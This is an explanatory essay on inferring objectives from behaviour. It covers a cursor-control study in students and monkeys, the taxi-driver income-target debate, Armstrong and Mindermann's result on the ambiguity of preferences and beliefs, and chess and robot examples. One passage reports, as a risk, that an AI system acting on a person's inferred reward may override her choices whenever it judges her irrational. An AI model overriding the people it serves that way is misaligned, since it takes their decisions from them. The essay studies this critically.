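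Sadeghi and colleagues simulated 500 trials for each objective at every level of difficulty. The two kinds of player succeeded about equally often, but they differed in other ways:

| | Position control | Velocity control |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trial | The cursor swings around the centre | The cursor drifts slowly or rests off-centre |
| Delay between cursor and hand | Longer | Shorter |
| Size of hand movements relative to cursor movements | Larger | Smaller |
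| Correlation between the cursor's average position and average velocity | Weak | Fairly strong |

The equation for the cursor helps to explain the hand movements, because the hand only has to mirror the cursor to hold it still but has to go further to bring it back to the centre. A reviewer, whose comments the journal eLife published with the study, helped to explain the correlation by pointing out that the cursor starts at the centre, so its average velocity depends only on where it finishes. A strong correlation therefore means that the cursor tended to finish on the side where it had spent most of the trial, as it would if the player made little effort to bring it back.

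These differences appear over many trials. To classify a single trial, the researchers measured the cursor's distance from the centre and its speed, each as a root mean square (RMS), a kind of average that ignores direction. A cursor that swings smoothly 1 cm to either side of the centre once a second has an RMS position of 0.7 cm and an RMS velocity of 4.4 cm per second. A cursor that rests 4 cm from the centre for nearly the whole trial has an RMS position of about 4 cm and an RMS velocity near zero. The researchers then used 2,250 simulated trials of each kind to train a classifier, a program that separates the kinds by these two numbers.

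For each new trial, the classifier estimates the probability that the player was using position control. The researchers labelled the trial "position" if the probability was above 95%, "velocity" if it was below 5%, and "uncertain" otherwise. On new simulated trials, the classifier mislabelled 6.2% of position trials as velocity and 5.5% of velocity trials as position. These trials came from the same model as the training data, so real players could well be harder to classify.

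### People who had been told what to do

As a test, the experimenters told one of the other two groups of students to keep the cursor at the centre at all times, and the second to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The groups succeeded about equally often, as the simulations had predicted. People told to keep the cursor central had longer delays (p = 0.004) and larger hand movements relative to the cursor's (p < 0.001), and their cursors moved faster for a given distance from the centre (p < 0.001).

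The classifier labelled most trials in each group correctly. Sadeghi and colleagues also averaged its probabilities over all of each person's trials, and report that this correctly identified the objective of all twelve people. Random guessing would get all twelve right only once in 4,096 attempts. The classifier was not trained on any human trials. The researchers did adjust the simulated players to succeed about as often as real people, but success rates do not distinguish the two objectives.

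The result is less clear for some individuals than for the groups. One reviewer noted that the classifier split some instructed people's trials almost equally between the two objectives. The classifier may have been wrong about those trials, or the people may not have followed their instructions. Someone trying to keep the cursor central may settle for holding it still when the game gets difficult. An instruction is good evidence of a person's objective, but it doesn't guarantee that they pursue it in every trial.

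Sadeghi and colleagues then applied the classifier to the players whose objectives they did not know. Of the six students who received no special instructions, one seemed to use mainly position control and another mainly velocity control. Monkey I seemed to prefer velocity control, and Monkey J position control.

### Trials that fit both objectives

According to the paper, a large number of trials fell between the two patterns, and the classifier left these uncertain. The paper does not give their share of the total, but a reviewer estimated that it might be more than a third.

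Some uncertainty is unavoidable because a cursor that sits motionless at the centre satisfies both objectives perfectly, so it is harder to tell which objective someone has when they play well. In the first version of their paper, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2023) labelled a trial when the probability of either objective exceeded 70%. A reviewer objected that the classifier often labelled real trials as position control when the cursor moved little, even though simulated trials of the two kinds overlapped in that region. The researchers raised the threshold to 95%, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves more trials unlabelled.

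The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether players switch objectives. If the classifier gives a monkey an average probability of 50%, the monkey may use position control in half its trials and velocity control in the rest. It may also care about both in every trial, or play in a way that neither objective describes. Switching would be most plausible if the trials formed two separate clusters. One reviewer thought that the many trials in between made switching much less plausible, and saw no real evidence that the monkeys changed objectives from trial to trial.

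Another reviewer built a player that never switched. It always tried to mirror the cursor with its hand. Because people can't see their hands during the game, the reviewer let the response vary between 1 and 1.05 times the cursor's distance from the centre. Suppose λ is 4 and the cursor is 5 cm to the right. With a multiplier of 1, the hand is 5 cm to the left and the cursor stays put. With a multiplier of 1.05, the hand is 5.25 cm to the left and the cursor returns at 1 cm per second. With a little noise added to the hand's movements, this player produced some trials in which the cursor swung around the centre and others in which it slowly drifted away. The reviewer concluded that a fixed strategy might explain the data more simply than constant switching.

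Sadeghi and colleagues replied that changing their simulated player's objective also works by changing how strongly it responds to the cursor, so a change in response can be interpreted as a change in objective. In further simulations, they kept the objective fixed and varied the noise, the delay and the penalty on effort. These changes affected how often the player succeeded but did not reproduce the differences between position and velocity control.

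The reply is convincing about the instructed groups, because random variation would not make one group of six differ so consistently from another. It is less convincing about single trials, because the reviewer had varied the strength of the response and the new simulations did not vary this independently of the objective. The researchers agreed that many models could produce the observed variability and that changes from one trial to the next are generally difficult to identify. In its final assessment, eLife calls the evidence mostly solid but asks for further validation of the two-way classification of uninstructed players.

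### Objectives missing from the list

The classifier can't identify a third objective. It can label a trial "uncertain", but that label means only that the trial fits both simulated players to some degree. A player with a different objective could still produce trials that are labelled "position" or "velocity" with high confidence. One reviewer thought the paper sometimes gave the false impression that the two objectives had emerged from the data, although the researchers had chosen them to simplify the problem.

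Sadeghi and colleagues chose objectives based on position and velocity because these quantities are the most directly related to keeping the cursor on the screen, and players can judge them more easily than acceleration. But neither objective quite matches what the game requires. As the reviewer noted, the game has no penalty anywhere on the screen and a very high penalty beyond the edge. A player who minimised that penalty would prefer the centre or a slow cursor only as a way of avoiding the edge. The researchers found the idea interesting but difficult to implement in their framework, where penalties rise with the square of position or velocity instead of jumping at a boundary.

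A mixture of position and velocity control would be easier to add. The model could penalise both, and researchers could estimate the ratio of q to v for each subject instead of choosing between the extremes. Sadeghi and colleagues agree that mixed objectives are likely and plan to study them. They began with the extremes to find out what distinguishes each objective, and because clear cases are the most useful for their later work on the brain. This is a sensible start, but "Monkey J uses position control" then means only that Monkey J's play looks more like position control than velocity control.

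### From students to monkeys

The results from the instructed students show that the method works on people. Applying it to monkeys also requires assuming that a monkey with a given objective moves the cursor much as a person with that objective would. Monkeys and people responded similarly as the task became more difficult, which supports this assumption. The simulations with different amounts of noise and delay also support it, because they suggest that quicker or less precise movements would not lead the method to infer the wrong objective for a monkey.

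There are still reasons for caution. The classifier learned from simulated players with a 1 kg hand and a screen that ended 10 cm from the centre. The paper gives the limit as 5 or 10 cm, and the students had 10, so the monkeys apparently had 5. A cursor resting 8 cm from the centre would be a clear sign of velocity control in a student, but a monkey with the smaller limit would already have failed. Monkey J also differed from the general pattern, because its hand movements did not gradually become smaller relative to the cursor's as the game became harder. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to individual variation, which they also found among the students, but that explanation is hard to check with only two monkeys.

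A better test for monkeys would be to start the cursor away from the centre. A position controller should bring it back, while a velocity controller should stop it where it is. The researchers found the two objectives easier to tell apart when they simulated random starting positions, but they left the experiment for later. One reviewer considered experiments that disturb the cursor essential for future work. Another pointed to research on how the eyes follow a moving target, where in 1961 Rashbass set position errors against velocity errors to see which dominated the response. This kind of experiment needs no instructions, so monkeys and people can be tested in the same way.

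### Why the monkey plays

Even a perfect classifier would not explain why a monkey plays the game. The monkeys were rewarded for keeping the cursor on the screen, which they could do by controlling either its position or its velocity, so they presumably played for the reward. Experimenters could test this by devaluing the reward, as they do with a rat's pellets. But the monkeys were well trained, and one might centre the cursor out of habit, without representing a central cursor as a goal. The classifier would still label its trials "position".

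Sadeghi and colleagues hope to use the labels to sort recordings of monkeys' brain activity. They can discard uncertain trials because a monkey can complete tens of thousands over many days. They suggest looking first at the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement, just before each trial begins. If activity there predicted whether the trial would look like position or velocity control, that would be evidence that the monkey had prepared to play differently, and that the difference was not just noise in its movements.

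## Taxi drivers who stop early: preference or mistake

Random errors in a monkey's movements average out over thousands of trials, but if a person makes the same mistake every day, more trials don't help to distinguish the mistake from a preference. New York taxi drivers may be an example, and economists have argued about them since the 1990s. A driver who doesn't own a cab typically pays a fixed fee to lease one for a twelve-hour shift, keeps all the fares and may go home at any time. Some economists think that drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount for the day.

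Suppose a driver always stops when she has earned $240:

| | Earnings per hour | Hours worked | Earnings for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | $40 | 6 | $240 |
| Slow day | $24 | 10 | $240 |

Over the two days she works 16 hours and earns $480. She would have earned $512 by working eight hours each day, or $544 by working ten hours on the busy day and six on the slow one. She may value reaching $240 for its own sake, or she may be making a mistake that costs her money. Trip records can help show whether real drivers behave like this.

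### Do drivers stop at a target?

Economists measure how hours respond to pay by the *wage elasticity*, the percentage by which hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1%. A driver who stops once she has earned a fixed target T works T/W hours when she earns W an hour, so her elasticity is −1. Standard economic theory predicts a positive elasticity when a rise in earnings is temporary, because a driver gains by moving her hours from low-paid times to high-paid ones.

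Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found significantly negative elasticities of hours worked with respect to wages in two of three samples. The samples came from drivers' handwritten trip sheets and covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers in 1994, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers in 1990, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers in 1988. The simplest estimates ranged from −0.62 to −0.19. Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, reviews their work in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014).

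An error in recorded hours can produce a negative elasticity, because hourly earnings are the day's income divided by the day's hours. If a driver earns $240 in eight hours but her trip sheet shows ten, her hourly earnings appear to be $24 instead of $30. Such errors make long hours appear to go with low hourly earnings, and alone they would produce an elasticity of −1. To avoid the problem, Camerer and colleagues predicted each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same date. The estimates became more negative in the two larger samples, between −1.31 and −0.93, and were close to zero in the smallest. But the corrected estimates rely on differences between dates, and the larger samples covered only eight days and three days. Anything else that differed between those days could have affected how long people drove.

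In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber instead modelled the decision a driver faces after each fare, to continue or go home, and asked whether it depended more on the hours worked or the money earned so far that day. He expected hours to matter more, since one day's luck hardly changes a driver's lifetime income, and he found that they did. Income had no significant effect. Yet when he compared daily hours with hourly earnings, as Camerer and colleagues had done, he too found a negative elasticity.

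The disagreement is partly about whether a good morning predicts a good afternoon. Camerer and colleagues describe earnings as correlated within a day, so a driver who goes home after a good morning probably misses a good afternoon. Farber found almost no such correlation in his data. If he is right, a good morning is just luck, and according to Crawford and Meng's *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011), standard theory predicts that it will hardly change a driver's hours.

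Farber then built a target income into his own model in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008). He concluded that drivers may have such a target, but that the same driver's target varied substantially from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. A target that varies this much predicts little, because a researcher can explain almost any stopping time by supposing that the target was different that day.

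Crawford and Meng constrained the target more tightly. In their model, a driver has one target for income and another for hours, and both equal what she can reasonably expect on that day. She reaches the income target first on an unexpectedly busy day and the hours target first on a slow one. Using Farber's data, they showed that this model could account for both of his 2005 results.

These studies all used small samples. Farber later obtained electronic records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year, and analysed just over five million shifts by a random sample of 8,802 drivers. He allowed for differences between drivers and for the day of the week, the time of year, holidays and a fare increase, so that the remaining changes in hourly earnings were mostly ones that drivers could not have predicted. He estimated the elasticity first from each driver's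 own recorded earnings, and then from the earnings of a separate group of drivers on the same day:

| Shifts | Elasticity from the driver's own earnings | Elasticity from other drivers' earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Day | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Night | −0.15 | 0.63 |

The second set of estimates, which avoids the recording problem, implies that drivers work about 6% longer when hourly earnings are unexpectedly 10% higher. Night drivers respond more, probably because they can see how the night is going before they decide when to stop, whereas day drivers have to hand the cab over. Farber also estimated a separate elasticity for each of nearly 2,500 drivers who had worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. Most of these elasticities were positive, and few were far below zero.

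### Dollars below and above the target

A driver could have a target without always stopping at it. In the model that Farber tested, money counts for more until she reaches her target income T. If Y is her income for the day, then

value = (1 + α)(Y − T) − effort, when Y is below T

value = (1 − α)(Y − T) − effort, when Y is at or above T

With α = 0.2, each dollar below the target T is worth 1.2 and each dollar above it is worth 0.8. On a very bad day, the driver stops before T because reaching it isn't worth the effort, and on a very good day she continues past it. In between, she stops at T, and the wage elasticity of her hours is −1. The model assumes that T is what she expects to earn, so a predictably busy Friday raises her target as well as her income. Only unexpected changes can make her behave like someone with a fixed target, and Farber found that these made up about an eighth of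 the variation in hourly earnings.

The middle range runs from −log(1 + α)/(1 + ν) to −log(1 − α)/(1 + ν), measured in log hourly earnings relative to the expected value, where 1/ν is the elasticity outside that range. With α = 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.5, a driver should stop at her target whenever hourly earnings are between about 6% below and 8% above what she expected. Earnings deviated from expectation by less than 6.7% on 90% of days, so roughly nine days in ten met this condition. (Farber's paper gives limits of −0.15 and 0.12 for these values, which are wider than his formula implies and would include about 98% of days.) An elasticity near −1 should therefore have been visible in the full sample. But the elasticity was 0.38 even in the half of days when earnings were within 1.8% of expectation, and 0.58 on the other days. Farber takes this difference as a weak sign that targets have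 some influence.

In a 2021 study, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than money earned early in the shift. They explain this with an income target that adjusts during the day, after a delay. Their finding is compatible with Farber's positive elasticities, because a busy day across the city gives every driver a reason to keep working, while one lucky fare raises a driver's income without making the next hour more profitable. There is strong evidence that New York drivers as a group don't stop at a fixed daily income, but they may still sometimes stop because of a moving target.

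### Preference, rule of thumb or dislike of rain

In Farber's formula, the target is part of the reward function. A driver with a $240 target who finishes with $220 feels the missing $20 as a loss, and going home at $240 on a busy day may be the best choice by her own standards. But she may care only about money and rest, and use $240 as a rule of thumb because watching a running total is easier than forecasting the evening. In that case, she makes a mistake whenever she follows the rule and goes home while fares are still plentiful.

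Camerer and colleagues found that inexperienced drivers had an elasticity of about −1. In Farber's much larger data, new drivers with lower elasticities were more likely to leave the industry, and those who stayed developed higher ones. This looks like people correcting a mistake, because drivers who valued the target for its own sake would have no reason to give it up. However, their tastes might have changed as they got used to an uncertain income. An economist who calls the change a correction is assuming that experienced drivers' choices are a better guide to what drivers want than beginners' choices are. This normative assumption is reasonable, but trip records can't confirm it.

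Farber's explanation of rainy days also depends on an assumption of this kind. Farber found that 7.1% fewer cabs were working when it rained, although hourly earnings were no higher. Cabs spent 4.8% more time with a passenger but covered 2.4% fewer miles with one because traffic was slower. This is good evidence against the suggestion, made by some economists, that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers earn more per hour and so reach their targets sooner. Farber concludes that some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant. They may also stop because they wrongly believe that rain is bad for business, in which case a more accurate belief would keep them on the road.

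### Three absurd explanations of one driver

Armstrong, who distinguished the levels of access to a system's workings, had already studied the general form of this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a planner and a reward function:

planner(reward function) = policy

Here the planner also includes any false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the complete policy and only has to split it into these two parts.

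Take the driver who continues below $240 and stops at $240 or more. At least three odd splits reproduce her behaviour exactly:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the $240 rule, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts mechanically |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
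| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and always makes the worst choice |

For example, suppose she has earned $250. Under the second split, the reward is 1 for stopping and 0 for driving on, so the greedy planner stops. Under the third, the reward is −1 for stopping and 0 for driving on, so the anti-greedy planner, which picks the lower reward, also stops.

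An observer can also reverse a sensible explanation and still fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Combining this planner with the negative of the original reward function produces the original behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. So if the driver's behaviour fits someone who wants money and rest and is fairly good at getting them, it fits equally well someone who wants poverty and exhaustion and is just as consistently bad at getting them.

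Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed policy. The theorem matters for building an assistant to help the driver. Borrowing a result by Everitt and colleagues, they measure an assistant's failure by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function, and we can't rule out that reward function from the driver's behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

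More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. If the city introduced a surcharge and the driver began to stop at $260, the full policy and all three splits would already include that change. Observing the agent in new environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but only if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

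Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that Occam's razor does not let us reject these explanations as too complex. Scientists constantly use this principle to choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can obtain the policy by running one on the other. The pair therefore contains all the information in the policy, and can't be much simpler than it:

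K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward function) + a small constant

Each absurd pair also takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy. The first pair needs an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function that is always zero. The second needs a rule that picks the largest number, and a reward function that gives 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. So

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant

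Together, these inequalities mean that no explanation of the driver's behaviour can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little complexity, because it takes only an instruction to change the signs in both parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove some steps of the argument and only make a case for others:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function can fit any policy | Proved |
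| The three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short |
| A reversed explanation is about as simple as the original | Proved for the same languages |
| Ordinary programming languages are of this kind | Argued informally |
| A sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones | Conjectured |

The condition on languages is necessary because an explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation of the driver is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Few people would call that language reasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

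The argument depends mostly on the conjecture. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit in its shortest program. If reversing the signs takes ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less probable than the original, even though ten bits is a tiny part of the whole program. A preference for simplicity could therefore rule out the explanation that the driver wants poverty and exhaustion. It could also rule out the three absurd pairs if the sensible explanation were a few bits shorter than they are. But if the sensible explanation is hundreds of bits longer, a preference for simplicity will overwhelmingly favour an absurd one.

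There is some reason to expect the explanation that the driver stops too early by mistake to be longer than the $240 rule, which contains a single number. To describe a driver who wants money and rest but stops too early, an economist must specify how much she values an hour of rest, which determines when she should have stopped, and how far she falls short in every kind of situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

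Armstrong and Mindermann add that people differ in what they judge to be rational. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An explanation that matches one person's judgement therefore includes information that isn't in the observed behaviour. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation would probably solve the whole problem.

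Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure also counts a program's running time, though for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three pairs, but an observer could then combine two of them and claim that the driver wants nothing and follows her rule mechanically on some days, and wants to do exactly what she does on others.

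### Preferences as a useful part of the program

One objection to the conjecture starts from the way programmers divide long programs into modules, because reusing a module makes the whole program shorter. In a discussion with Armstrong, one commenter gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends for the second period. A description that separates each team's aim from its tactics needs only a small change to predict what happens next. The commenter suggested that preferences would be useful to an AI system for the same reason.

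The taxi driver shows how this could make the conjecture false. Her full policy includes what she would do if fares rose, if her rent doubled or if someone offered her an office job. If she wants money and rest, a short list of what she values may help explain all these choices. The shortest program for the policy might then already contain something like a reward function and a planner, and separating them would add almost nothing to its length.

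Armstrong replied that the modules that make a program shortest may not be the ones that separate preferences from everything else. A mind could use the same machinery for wanting, believing and choosing. He accepted that the commenter might be right and that researchers should investigate it empirically. The commenter's argument gives a reason to expect useful modules, but it doesn't show that the module an AI system finds will be the one people would call preferences. The shortest program for the driver might well contain a part that tracks how far she is from $240, but finding that part wouldn't settle whether she values the target or merely uses it.

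### Modelling particular errors

A more practical reply is to make some assumptions about how the planner works. Researchers have modelled people who look only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and have inferred their preferences and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several such studies by Owain Evans and colleagues, and think more work of this kind could succeed. They also describe a method that starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adapts it to a person's systematic errors.

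This can work for the taxi driver. An economist might consider two planners, one that weighs up every hour correctly and one that always follows a rule of thumb, and see which better predicts her choices when conditions change. If a temporary bonus of $50 an hour doesn't keep her on the road, the rule of thumb looks more likely. But the economist has chosen the list of errors and decided what counts as a plausible preference. The driver could value going home once she has made $240 enough to turn down the bonus. The method succeeds by adding normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann say it must.

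Another proposal is to derive the planner from the limits of human brains. If thinking takes time and effort, a rule of thumb may be the best a person can do, and some apparent errors would be efficient. The $240 rule is a good candidate for such an error because it needs so little thought. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach seems extremely difficult to apply, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. The human taste for sugar is one reason to doubt that assumption.

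Calling behaviour a mistake can also cause harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system acting on a person's inferred reward function may gain by overriding her choices whenever it classifies her as irrational. A taxi company might build software on the assumption that drivers want money and that going home early is an error. The software would then count every driver it persuaded to stay out as a success, including those who wanted to go home.

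### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

Stuart Russell questioned whether the result mattered in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but said he had sometimes won by accident when secretly trying to lose to his young daughter at chess. The explanation is ridiculous for Kasparov because he was playing a public match with $700,000 at stake. To rule it out on those grounds, an observer must already know that people care about prize money and championships.

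Armstrong later suggested that large language models may have absorbed such knowledge from human writing. He told GPT-3, an early model of this kind, that Kasparov had made a poor move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The reply was that he did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the reply was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong concluded that language models can supply the missing assumptions and so overcome the problem for humans.

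This leaves the theorem intact, because the assumptions still come from what people have written. Armstrong also warned that a model might describe human flourishing fluently without having the same concept of it as people do, and that people have no definition that covers every future situation. A commenter doubted whether the training text was good enough, since writers seldom state the exact goal behind an action and often get it wrong. The test was also very small. One early model answered a few questions, and its answers matched common sense in cases where common sense is clear.

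The taxi driver is a harder case because people's judgements differ. Some will say that a driver who goes home while the street is full of customers is making a mistake, and others will say that she is entitled to decide that $240 is enough. A language model trained on all their opinions would learn the disagreement too.

### When the driver is misinformed

Economists usually treat beliefs as a separate unknown instead of including them in the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the models economists use for people who make a series of choices while considering the future. The two fields developed separately but arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the softmax rule. Both start from a policy and try to infer a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action will lead to.

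Suppose our driver has earned $240 by mid-afternoon and would in fact earn $40 in the next hour. She goes home. Any of these drivers would do the same:

| Value of an hour off | What she expects to earn | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | $40 | Picks the better option |
| $30 | $25 | Picks the better option |
| $30 | $40 | Always stops at $240 |

The first driver prefers her free time, the second is misinformed, and the third applies a rule that doesn't serve her. A researcher could test for misinformation by showing each driver an accurate forecast. The second driver should then stay out another hour, while the other two should still go home. The test works because each explanation specifies exactly how the driver decides. It would not rule out the absurd pairs, which can also match a driver's response to the forecast.

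Without such experiments, there are too many unknowns to infer from behaviour alone. With ten possible situations and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent probabilities, one for each situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it. Most of these are beliefs, because the driver needs an expectation about where each action leads from each situation.

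Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those beliefs from data on what happens. Farber's test of the target model uses a version of this assumption, that a driver expects to earn what Farber's statistical model predicts from the date. An economist who assumed rational expectations would rule out the possibility that the misinformed driver was mistaken, and would conclude from her going home that she valued her time at more than $40 an hour.

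Even when researchers know the driver's beliefs and discount factor, they must still restrict the rewards. They often fix the reward for one action in every situation, for example by setting the reward for going home to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, however well the model fits.

Sometimes a researcher can reverse the procedure and infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the beliefs, a player's serve directions then reveal how likely the player thinks each serve is to help win the game. The reward assumption is easy to accept for professionals, but it is still normative and would fail for a parent playing against a child.

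Some uses of IRL don't require separating preferences, beliefs and errors. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues used IRL in Google Maps to infer drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The program can predict that a driver will avoid a hilly road without knowing whether she dislikes hills or overestimates how long the road takes. The difference matters when the program shows her the true travel time, or when somebody has to decide whether building a flatter road would make her better off.

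Reading the driver's thoughts would seem to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this in which a poker player called Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare cards. She may want to win the money, and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call.

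Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader can tell from the programs which Alice wants the money, provided that the variable "P_win" stands for her chance of winning.

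## A chess program, a robot and a microprocessor

Programmers choose descriptive names such as "P_win" to help one another, so a program's objective is often easy to find. A traditional chess program is a good example, because it keeps the objective separate from the method of pursuing it. A small one could look like this:

```
value(position):
    if the opponent is in checkmate: return 1000
    if the program is in checkmate: return -1000
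    return program's material - opponent's material
        (pawn 1, knight 3, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9)

search(position, depth):
    if depth = 0 or the game is over: return value(position)
    scores = search(next, depth - 1) for every position "next"
             that one legal move can produce
    if it is the program's turn: return the largest score
    otherwise: return the smallest score

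play(position, depth):
    make the legal move whose resulting position "next"
    has the largest search(next, depth - 1)
```

The *evaluation function*, here called "value", assigns a number to any position. The search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, assuming the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. In the terms used for the taxi driver, the evaluation function is the reward function and the search is the planner. The beliefs are the current position and the rules of chess, and both are correct.

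From these few lines, a reader can predict that the program will give up a knight for a rook, because the trade leaves it two points better off, and that it will ignore a free queen if it can force checkmate. The reader can also find a flaw in the code, which has no line for stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. A program that is a queen ahead will therefore count a stalemate as worth 9 and may turn a won game into a draw.

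Search depth matters as much as the piece values. Suppose material is level and the program's queen can take a pawn that another pawn guards. At depth 1, the program looks only at its own move, counts a gain of 1 and takes the pawn. At depth 2, it also looks at the reply, in which it loses the queen, and the total is 1 − 9 = −8. An observer who saw only the depth-1 program's games, and assumed it planned competently, might infer that it valued a pawn more than a queen. Anyone with the code would see the two piece values and the search depth, and would attribute the mistake to the planner. Trip records could not show whether the taxi driver's choices came from the driver's objectives or from poor planning.

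Someone who has read the chess program's code knows what it maximises, but usually has to run it to find out which move it will make. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to roughly 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions.

### A queen that comes out early

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a story told by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The designer of one chess program had complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the rival program amounted to "I should get my queen out early".

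One extra line of code could give the small program above this tendency. Suppose a programmer adds a tenth of a point for every square a piece can move to, a sensible way to favour active pieces. After each side has moved its king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares. From h5, at the edge of the board, it could move to 13. No other piece can gain as many squares for itself in one move, so the program is likely to bring its queen out, even though the new line treats all pieces alike.

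Cummins describes several other ways it could happen, and sets one aside as boring. A program might have a rule that constructs the goal "deploy the highest-rated piece" in certain situations. While running, it would construct the goal of deploying the queen, which a reader could find in the computer's memory but not in the program. He is interested in cases where the goal is in neither place.

A chess program might consider its weakest pieces first and move the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. This ought to delay the queen's deployment. But if the programmers set the standard for "acceptable" to suit the aggressive middle part of the game, few opening moves will meet it, and the program will move the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect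 the program's knights. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal.

An experimenter could find out which explanation is right by having the program play opponents too weak to exploit poor tactics in the centre. If those tactics are the cause, the queen should stay at home in these games. If the cause is the standard for an acceptable move, the queen should still come out, but relaxing the standard should keep it at home.

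Cummins also considers a program that does contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He argues that we still should not say the program believes it should deploy the queen. It executes the rule, much as a rubber band executes "if pulled, stretch". The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores that information and reasons from it, but it can't reason about the rule or test it against evidence.

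By this standard, our small program doesn't know that a queen is worth 9 either. It still has a represented goal in the sense used for the rats, because it computes a value for each position and uses those values to choose its move. Getting the queen out early is only a behavioural objective. Cummins agrees with Dennett that such descriptions are common and useful, but he objects to using them without asking how they relate to what the system explicitly represents. The chess examples support his objection, because the same description fits several mechanisms that would respond differently to a new opponent or a changed setting.

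### A robot that fires at blue

In a short essay from 2011, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a robot with a camera and a laser. Its entire program is roughly this:

```
repeat:
    move forward and sweep the camera
    if the blue level in the image is above the threshold:
        stop and fire the laser at the blue area
```

Anyone who watched the robot among blue objects would say its goal was to get rid of them. Alexander then puts the robot in different surroundings, including a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would remove the hologram, but every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and fires through the hologram.

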